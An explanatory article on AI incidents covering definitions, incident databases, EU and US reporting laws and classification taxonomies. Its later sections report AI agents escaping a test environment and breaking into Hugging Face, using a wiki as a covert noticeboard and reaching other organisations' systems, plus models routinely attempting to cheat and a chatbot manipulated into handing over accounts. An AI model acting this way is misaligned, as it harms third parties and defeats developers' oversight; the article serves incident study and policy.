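# How AI incidents threaten safety and security, and how the evidence is reviewed and used

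## What counts as an AI incident, and how safety differs from security

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harming people, property or the environment. Some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. Researchers, public bodies and volunteers collect and compare accounts of these events to learn how AI systems fail and how serious the consequences are. This work involves both safety and security, two long-standing concerns in engineering. A system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, and secure if nobody can access, change or disable it or its data without permission.

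The following car crash was a safety failure, since nobody had attacked the car. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was driving near Williston, Florida, with its "Autopilot" driver-assistance feature switched on. A tractor-trailer drove across the highway, the car did not brake, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that Tesla had not designed the control system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system could not do so. The Board also found that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long stretches.

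The model security incident in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) involves a customer-support chatbot that can change accounts. An attacker writes messages that lead it to hand over control of someone else's account. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the chatbot acts on the messages it receives. No one is injured, but the owner loses the account.

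Some events involve both safety and security. *SoK*, May, Krüger and Leich's 2024 survey of 240 AI incidents, cites the risk of someone maliciously controlling driver-assistance systems through over-the-air updates, the software that carmakers send to their vehicles wirelessly. It does not describe a particular crash. An intruder who sends a false update this way has breached security. If the car then brakes or steers wrongly, the people in it face the same danger as the driver in Florida.

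### Incident, near miss, hazard and vulnerability

The update example also helps distinguish four terms that writers on AI often confuse. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In this example, it is an update channel that accepts forged software. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident, with or without an attacker. Autopilot's inability to recognise a crossing truck was a hazard on every highway where trucks cross. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the tampered car brakes hard and the road behind it is empty. If another car hits it, the event is an incident.

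Engineers sometimes use "hazard" more strictly. Dobbe quotes Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst surrounding conditions. Her definition covers only states that the system should never be in, so that designers can work to rule them out. The wider definition, which requires only that harm be plausible, suits people who collect warnings.

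"Incident" means different things in different fields. In aviation, an incident is usually less serious than an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns a crew member. Most AI policy documents use "incident" for the harmful event and another term for the close call, so a reader who assumes the aviation meaning will reverse some of the definitions.

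### Three definitions and one stopped bank transfer

The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and researchers, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. It uses the word "alleged" because its editors do not rule on whether each claim is true. Under Atherton and McGregor's test, an AI system is implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system can be implicated even if other causes contributed more.

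The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm actually occurs. Under its definition, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly harm health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). An event that could plausibly cause such harm but has not, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. A more severe incident, such as one that causes a death, is a serious incident, and the most severe is a disaster, which may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

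*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a third definition, used by the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). An incident is "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". It must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes harm or could cause it.

Atherton and McGregor describe an event that shows how much these definitions differ. A fraudster clones a voice with AI and persuades a victim to transfer money, but a bank employee notices and stops the transfer. The AI Incident Database counts this as near harm and therefore an incident, provided that a source documents both the scam and the intervention. Under the OECD definition, it is a near miss and therefore a hazard if only the money is considered. But Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, so the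 event could be an incident if the call left the victim badly shaken. The AIAAIC definition includes potential harm, but the event must become public and someone must judge the foiled fraud to be a disruption or an emergency.

Small changes to the story change how it is classified. In the entries below, only the bank employee's case under the AI Incident Database is the organisation's own ruling. The others are based on the organisations' published wording.

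| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim sends the money | Incident | Incident, since financial loss counts as harm to property | Incident, once public |
| A bank employee stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard, unless the victim suffered other harm | Incident if public and disruptive enough |
| The cloning tool refuses to copy the voice | Usually not an incident | Hazard at most | Probably not an incident |
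| Researchers show that the tool could copy any voice | Issue | Hazard | Probably not an incident |

The refusal falls outside near harm because Atherton and McGregor use the term for cases where something outside the system prevents the harm. In their example, a robot behaves dangerously. The event is near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

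The database uses "issue" for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the term after reports that did not qualify as incidents had accumulated in the review queue. One such report described how slight changes to a street sign could fool machine-learning systems, a real weakness that nobody had exploited. Under the current guide, a vulnerability becomes an incident when attackers use it, or when an attempt on a real target nearly causes harm and only an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevents it, so a blocked probe does not automatically qualify.

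There is a strong case for counting near misses if the aim is to learn from them. The International Civil Aviation Organization's category of "serious incident" covers events in which an accident nearly happened, and LVNL's *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, a page from Dutch air traffic control, notes that serious incidents and accidents differ only in the result. The same faults may lie behind both. One argument against counting near misses is legal. A definition that triggers a duty to report needs a clear boundary, and Sidhu and colleagues still list the line between a realised incident and a near miss as an open problem. A count of "incidents" under the OECD definition leaves out events that the AI Incident Database includes, so the difference between their totals is not a measure of how dangerous AI is.

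The word "sudden" in the AIAAIC definition also makes it hard to classify harm that builds up gradually. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, with the help of a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The harm built up case by case, so on a strict reading the AIAAIC wording fits the scandal's exposure better than the harm itself. The OECD wording covers a "series of events", and the AI Incident Database includes a traceable series of occurrences.

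### Safety and security

May and colleagues describe safety as the aim that a system not harm itself, its users or the environment. They distinguish human safety, which concerns injury to people, from functional safety, which concerns whether the system performs its function correctly, including when a part fails. Failures may be systematic, such as a design or programming fault that recurs under the same conditions, or they may occur in the hardware.

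Their definition ties safety to the system operating as intended, which fits the Florida crash poorly. Tesla had never designed Autopilot to recognise a truck in that position, so the system had not lost an ability it was supposed to have. The crash supports Leveson's first lesson, as Dobbe reports it, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. On this view, safety is a property of the whole arrangement, including the driver's habits, the maker's warnings and the rules on where the feature may run, so no test of the software alone can establish it.

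May and colleagues define security as protecting a software system against unauthorised parties, and they divide it into six goals. The hijacked chatbot can violate all of them. Confidentiality means that data stay secret, and it fails if the chatbot reveals the owner's address. Integrity means that data stay correct, and it fails when the attacker has the recovery e-mail changed. Availability means that data and services stay reachable, and it fails when the owner can no longer log in. These three goals are known as the "CIA triad". Authorisation means that only people with permission can act, and the attacker never had permission. Accountability means that the operator can trace each action to whoever was behind it, which the operator cannot do if the log contains only "chatbot changed account". Non-repudiation means that nobody can credibly deny afterwards what they did. Without it, the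 company cannot prove who asked for the change.

People often separate safety from security by whether there was a malicious attacker, but this rule is not always reliable. It treats accidents as safety matters and attacks as security matters, which works for the Florida crash and for the chatbot but misclassifies some other incidents of both kinds.

A security breach can happen without malice. The definition of *Incident* in the US Department of Energy's directives covers occurrences that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information "without lawful authority", whatever the motive. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools over several steps, to tidy up its storage, and the agent deletes the medication records. Nobody attacked the hospital, but the integrity and availability of its information are compromised, and patients may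 get the wrong drug. Atherton and McGregor's security category allows for such cases because it includes systems that somebody has given unsafe authority. Whether a breach requires malice became a pressing question in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems that nobody had meant them to enter.

A malicious act also doesn't always involve a security breach. In the voice-cloning scam, the fraudster is malicious but doesn't break into anything. The cloning tool may have worked as its maker designed it, and the victim makes the transfer personally. It is better to ask two separate questions about each event: who or what was harmed, and which security goal, if any, failed. Either answer can be "none", but the false car update involves both harm and a security failure.

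### Misbehaviour, misuse and risk

Incidents also differ in their origin. May and colleagues attribute each one to either misbehaviour, in which an AI system acts otherwise than intended, or misuse, in which a person uses an AI system wrongly, in a technical or an ethical sense. These categories do not correspond to safety and security. For example, a programming fault that exposes private files is misbehaviour that compromises security, and a person can misuse a secure system to hurt someone.

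The Florida crash is also hard to classify under this distinction. The safety board found that the car's design let the driver use the automation "in ways inconsistent with manufacturer guidance", which sounds like technical misuse. It also found that the design permitted overreliance, which places much of the responsibility on the system. May and colleagues' wording does not settle which label applies, because their introduction refers to *intentionally* wrong use, while the category they applied to the incidents does not mention intent. A driver who trusts the automation too much may fit only the category's wording. Atherton and McGregor avoid having to choose one label by treating misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an event. Their approach describes cases like this one more accurately, but it does not produce the simple percentages that single labels allow.

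Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby, even if the explosion itself is no more likely. The simplest calculation multiplies likelihood by severity. A fault that occurs once in a million trips and kills one person each time causes, on average, one death per million trips. But a rare catastrophe and frequent small harms can have the same product, which hides the difference between them. Leveson objects more generally that probabilities may not be the best way to understand safety, and Dobbe prefers to specify the dangerous situations and build in constraints against them. May and colleagues also report a narrower usage in security, where "risk" means the actual exploitation of a weakness. An incident record gives direct evidence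 about severity but much less about likelihood, because trips on which nothing went wrong are not recorded.

Aviation and computer security kept records of failures and weaknesses long before anyone did so for AI. Airlines and regulators archive accidents and close calls so that one operator's failure can warn the rest. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he credits these archives with part of the decline (training and better technology also contributed). In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives every publicly disclosed weakness a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way; it held 141,076 entries when he wrote. At that time, AI had only scattered lists that individuals kept in Google Docs and on GitHub. McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on the two older systems, and it opened to the public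 in late 2020. Aircraft operate in a well-defined setting, but AI can be used in any, and the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* page acknowledges that the field lacks aviation's clear definitions. The database's editors therefore decide what to admit using a set of rules that grows as they consider new cases.

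## Where incident records come from

Most records of AI incidents start with a news story. A reader sends a link to a database, and an editor decides whether the event qualifies as an incident. Some AI companies must now report serious incidents to a public authority, which may never publish what it learns. The databases and the official reports cover different events, and some events appear in neither.

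### From a news story to a numbered record

In an early case in the AI Incident Database, a social network's software translated a user's "good morning" post as "attack them", and the user was arrested. To add a case like this, somebody fills in an online form with a link to a public account, which may be a press article, a legal complaint or a company's own disclosure. If nobody has published a victim's story, the victim has no link to submit. According to McGregor, the database stores each report's author, submitter, publication date and event date, among other details.

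An editor then applies the database's definition. Here the arrest is the alleged harm, and the translation software is implicated because a correct translation, "good morning", would not have led to an arrest. The editor also checks whether the event is already in the database. If it is, the new report goes under the existing incident number. Otherwise the event gets a new number, and the database credits whoever submitted it first.

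This grouping keeps one much-discussed event from looking like many. Incident 3, the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, already had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor wanted several reports per event so that readers could compare accounts when people disagreed, as they did about how far technology or human factors had caused the crashes. Because reports differ in wording, having several also makes a record easier to find in a search. He treated the number of reports as a rough sign of public interest. He noted that heavily reported incidents are typically more damaging, more sensational or both, so a large number of reports is poor evidence that an event was severe.

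The database lets outside groups analyze the incidents and attach their own classifications to the records. McGregor designed it this way because members of the Partnership on AI, which first ran the database, often disagreed. Technology companies fund and govern the Partnership jointly with non-profit groups. Its members could not agree to endorse a Google competition for reducing bias in image recognition, because they were divided over whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people. The first version of the database did not give incidents titles, since McGregor expected the members to struggle to agree on the wording.

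The AI Incident Database held just over 1,000 reports in 2020. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By early 2026 there were 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, still about four reports per incident. The growth partly reflects more press attention and more collecting of reports, so it alone does not show that AI was causing more harm.

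### Events that do not fit into one record

The translation case has one victim and a clear date. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, describe several kinds of event that are much harder to record.

The start and end of an incident can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty algorithm. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. The editors could have created a record for each family, but they created a single one for the whole scandal, Incident 101, so a count of incidents gives all those families together the same weight as the one mistranslated greeting.

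Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem because they run for years and change over time. A single fake can have its own record if journalists have covered it in enough detail, as with a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Often the press describes only the campaign, so the editors record the whole campaign as one incident.

Repetition is another difficulty, because a translation system that assumes a doctor is a man will make the same mistake for many users. The database calls such a repeat a "variant", an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. Editors can link variants to that incident without writing up each one from scratch.

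The rule is harder to apply to car crashes. If one car brakes for no reason on a motorway and another of the same model misreads a stop sign, the causes differ and the crashes are separate incidents. But press reports often leave out the technical details needed to tell such crashes apart. Incident 711 concerns a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, all of which appear under that one number.

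Incident records may also be missing facts. Some are facts the company knows but the editors can't get, such as which version of a model was running. Others are lost for good because nobody kept the logs or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues point out that a legal duty to report would help only with facts the company still has. They add that causation is always partly a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

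The database's basic editing method does not grade this uncertainty, but one of the classification schemes built on it marks each technical cause as known or potential. For incidents that nobody has classified this way, a researcher has to read the underlying reports to find out how well supported the account is.

### Other collections

The AIAAIC repository also relies on people to choose its entries. It grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search the news. Software can scan far more articles than volunteers can read, but it has to determine from an article's wording whether an AI system played a part and whether anyone was harmed, which even experienced editors find hard.

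The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses rather than incidents, as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list does in computer security. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies existing incident records.

| Collection | How entries get in | What an entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit published reports and editors check them | An incident, with all its reports |
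| AIAAIC | Curators select cases by hand | An incident or controversy |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software searches the news | An incident or hazard in the news |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Contributors report weaknesses | A weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The tracker reuses existing records | A known incident with new classifications |

These collections are less independent than their number suggests. McGregor thanks Pownall and other list-keepers for collecting many of the AI Incident Database's first cases. The OECD monitor and AIAAIC draw on the same kind of public reports as the AI Incident Database, and a tracker that reclassifies existing records is also missing whatever those records left out. If all of them contain few incidents of a certain type, the likely reason is that the press rarely covers that type.

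Some specialised collections partly avoid this problem. The Database of AI Litigation records court cases, which may involve disputes that no newspaper covered. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers a single kind of event, so its editors can apply expertise that the editors of a general collection lack.

### What the press does not report

Journalists need an event to report, and they prefer one with a victim they can name, so they are less likely to cover harm that is slow or spread thinly across many people. Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud most often to viewers who already doubted the result. No viewer could have discovered this from their own screen, and it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. The database's editors accept such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them among the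 most difficult to analyse and compare.

Language also affects which incidents are recorded. By 2024, 96 named people had submitted reports from about 1,200 websites to the AI Incident Database. The database includes incidents from outside English-speaking countries, such as an offensive Facebook translation about a birthday ceremony for the king of Thailand. But a small group of volunteers can only submit what they find and can read. If most of them read English, an event covered only by a local newspaper in another language will probably be missed until an international outlet covers it. A low count for a country may therefore be a poor measure of how safely people use AI there.

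The largest gap may be inside AI companies, where reporters can't see incidents until somebody tells them. Several cases in 2026 showed how easily such incidents stay hidden. *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, describes how thousands of AI agents used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers worked this out from the wiki's pages, where they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Independent researchers also revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* dates their account to September, four months later.

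Companies can also miss events, and so fail to disclose them, if they don't review their own test runs. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The German technology site suggests that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, prompted the review.

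### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting is meant to capture these internal events. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties, only one of which currently applies.

Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. They must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the definition. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

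- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses.

*EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software developers, summarises the deadlines. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and the most severe categories. A provider without all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

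These deadlines were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Since Article 73 addresses providers of high-risk systems, its deadlines should have no practical effect until those duties apply. The European Commission had already drafted guidance and a reporting template, and consulted on them from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

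Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful models. These providers must record serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate template for these reports and notes that the Commission does not consider reporting an incident an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

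In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* puts the maximum fine at one million dollars per violation. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

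| Duty | Who must report | In force in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No, from 1 January 2027 |

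### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in July why this might happen. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited, so only the fourth category could apply.

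That category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and an incident must meet three conditions to qualify. First, the model must use "deceptive techniques" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did bypass restrictions and use stolen information to complete their task, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide this. Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The breach took place during an evaluation, but that evaluation tested hacking skill in a closed environment, so this condition is arguably met. Third, the event must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find this condition the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in did little damage and the law is meant to address mass casualties.

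They also object that the law requires a company to determine whether its model was deceptive, or whether catastrophe has become more likely, before it knows whether it has to report. A company often cannot answer those questions until someone has investigated. Even when a report is due, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Such a report would not show how strong the test environment was, how long the agents went unnoticed or whether there had been earlier warnings.

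In Europe, by contrast, a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

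Other lawyers doubt that the Act covered the breach at all. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. OpenAI had meant to run a closed test, but its agents went beyond it. According to Hardwareluxx, one Commission official says the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. That reading seems sensible, since the exemption was presumably written for tests that stay inside the laboratory, but the Commission has not yet had to defend it in a published decision.

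*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for more information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. So far the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

A company may report an event that it had no duty to report, so OpenAI's notification does not settle where the European threshold lies. OpenAI's other incidents suggest that it interprets its duty to report narrowly. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried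 to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report.

The accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv says it did not. ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesman who, when asked about the wiki, confirmed that an incident report from OpenAI had arrived but would not say when. He may have meant the report on Hugging Face, in which case both accounts could be correct, but neither article establishes this.

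### Proposals for better reporting

In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations. Its starting point is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that had been attacked and the AI companies' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the incidents did not come to light through them.

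The first recommendation is to make companies report near misses, such as a break-in that Hugging Face had blocked at the last step. The second is to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena also argue for this, because a company's most capable models are usually unreleased and may run with fewer safeguards. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) described a mandatory national-security regime that covered incidents only after a model's deployment. The events of 2026 suggest that this scope is too narrow.

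OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach. But a duty to monitor for such conduct is different from a duty to report it, and the wording concerns harm to confidential information, so it might leave out an agent that escapes and only posts messages on someone else's website.

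GovAI also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. After the Florida crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the car's design and published findings that Tesla might not have reached by investigating itself. The Hugging Face breach led only to voluntary investigations of limited scope. GovAI acknowledges that these produced concrete lessons, but they left important questions open. The EU does not require an outside investigation, even when a company has reported an incident.

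Under the remaining recommendations, developers would have to make their agents easier to identify, since the researchers who studied the German wiki had to rely on what the agents called themselves. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, which would prevent some of the permanent gaps that Paeth and colleagues describe. Regulators would test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. They would also check that developers had fixed the fault and that other companies had learned of it.

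*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other fields and recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and a channel for the public. Each would cover a weakness of the others. A mandatory system reaches only the companies and events that the law names, while the voluntary and public channels can pick up what falls outside it. The brief, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls for an independent investigation agency and a standard set of information in every report, with allowances for fields that have their own privacy rules.

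*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and finds that they differ in seven respects, including who reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. One of its questions is whether the agency that receives the reports should also be a regulator. People may be less frank with an agency that can fine them, but an agency without such powers may find it harder to get answers. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to encourage candid reports within a system that can still impose penalties.

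Company reports alone would still miss some incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each incident. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers, so no single provider would have had a malfunction to report. The draft also offers no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report an incident, although outsiders discovered the RubyGems and wiki cases.

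### Burden and confidentiality

Companies object that the rules are already costly and unclear. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized the terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident, many of which the Act leaves vague or undefined. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* calls the draft template extensive and the deadlines short, and notes that a company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines of that size may lead cautious companies to report every doubtful case, though less cautious ones may choose the narrowest reading of the rules.

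Reports of near misses would add to the workload. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, the few that mattered would be hard to find. GovAI's proposal therefore depends on a good reporting threshold. A threshold that a company can check quickly, such as whether an agent reached a computer outside its test environment, would be easier to apply than SB 53's questions about deception and catastrophic risk.

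Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Companies could report most events periodically and keep rapid notices for emergencies. In an emergency, they could send a brief notice first and the details once they had contained the problem. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a badly designed reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If only companies that carry out risk assessments have anything to report, a company can reduce its reporting by assessing less. Anthropic, for example, found three breaches when it reviewed its test runs because it searched for them. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies pool or anonymise some reports.

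The other objection is that a full report might reveal secrets, such as an unpatched security flaw or how a company builds its models. Arnold and Llerena accept that reports need clear confidentiality rules, but they criticise state laws that stop officials from passing on what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use. A state agency may lack the expertise to act on a national-security problem, while the federal government may never hear of it. The EU's Act does allow the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

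Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

Confidential reports can help a regulator or another developer prevent a similar incident, but they add little to public databases. The AI Incident Database requires a published account, so an incident that a company reports only to the AI Office or California's emergency office will not appear there. A stricter reporting law could therefore keep officials much better informed but leave the public record, on which most research relies, almost as incomplete as before. GovAI recommends that companies share lessons across the industry, but this would narrow the gap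 only if some of those lessons also reached the public.

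## How incidents are classified

An incident record describes one event. To learn how often AI systems cause financial loss or attackers exploit them, researchers have to label many records the same way and count the results. A taxonomy is a fixed set of these labels, and coding means assigning them to incidents.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk frameworks and notes that many of the general ones grew out of efforts to label incidents. The frameworks differ partly because they classify different things, such as the harm an incident did, its cause or the weakness an attacker used. Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety less of a problem than the competing definitions of "incident". A database can use several taxonomies at once, but lawmakers eventually have to reconcile conflicting legal definitions because these determine what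 a company has to report.

The AI Incident Database classifies incidents with taxonomy labels, but the labels are optional. When it held just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 with labels from a taxonomy of technical causes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that most entries still had only basic fields such as a title, a date and the alleged deployer. Anyone who counts only the labelled incidents therefore needs to know how the coders chose which ones to label.

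### What harm was done

Coders who use CSET's framework first check that the event qualifies as AI harm. Krawczyk and colleagues list four required elements: an entity that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

The coders then record whether the harm has occurred or might still occur, and whether it is tangible, meaning it involves observable injury, loss or damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the families' financial losses were tangible, but the indignity of a false accusation was not. The framework's designers, Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase, consider intangible harm inherently difficult to assess. The framework also sorts harm into categories such as physical health or safety, financial loss and violations of human rights.

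The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues risks from AI, has a "domain taxonomy" with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its AI Incident Tracker uses them to classify records from the AI Incident Database. The largest domain in the tracker is malicious actors, which consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The next largest is AI system safety, failures and limitations. Both names describe the source of the danger more than the damage, and an attack that exploits a fault in a car's software could fit either domain. The tracker also rates the severity of ten types of harm based on CSET's work, which provides some of the missing information about damage.

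The choice of headings can also separate safety from security. The AI Vulnerability Database files weaknesses under security, ethics or performance, with physical safety under performance. A researcher looking for dangers to people could miss some by searching only under security.

### Why it happened

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields: which entity caused the event, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The fields are quick to fill in but very broad. The mistranslated "good morning" post and a self-driving car that brakes for no reason would probably get the same three labels (AI, unintentional, after deployment), though an engineer would fix them quite differently.

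Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a more technical scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. It has three fields:

- **AI System Goals:** what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition
- **AI Methods and Technologies:** how it worked, such as a transformer neural network, the design behind most language models
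- **AI Failure Causes:** the technical reason for the failure, such as "concept drift", in which the world changes after the system has learned from older data

Outsiders rarely know the exact cause of an incident, so coders mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they only think it likely. They also link each label to a passage in a report and explain their reasoning in a comment.

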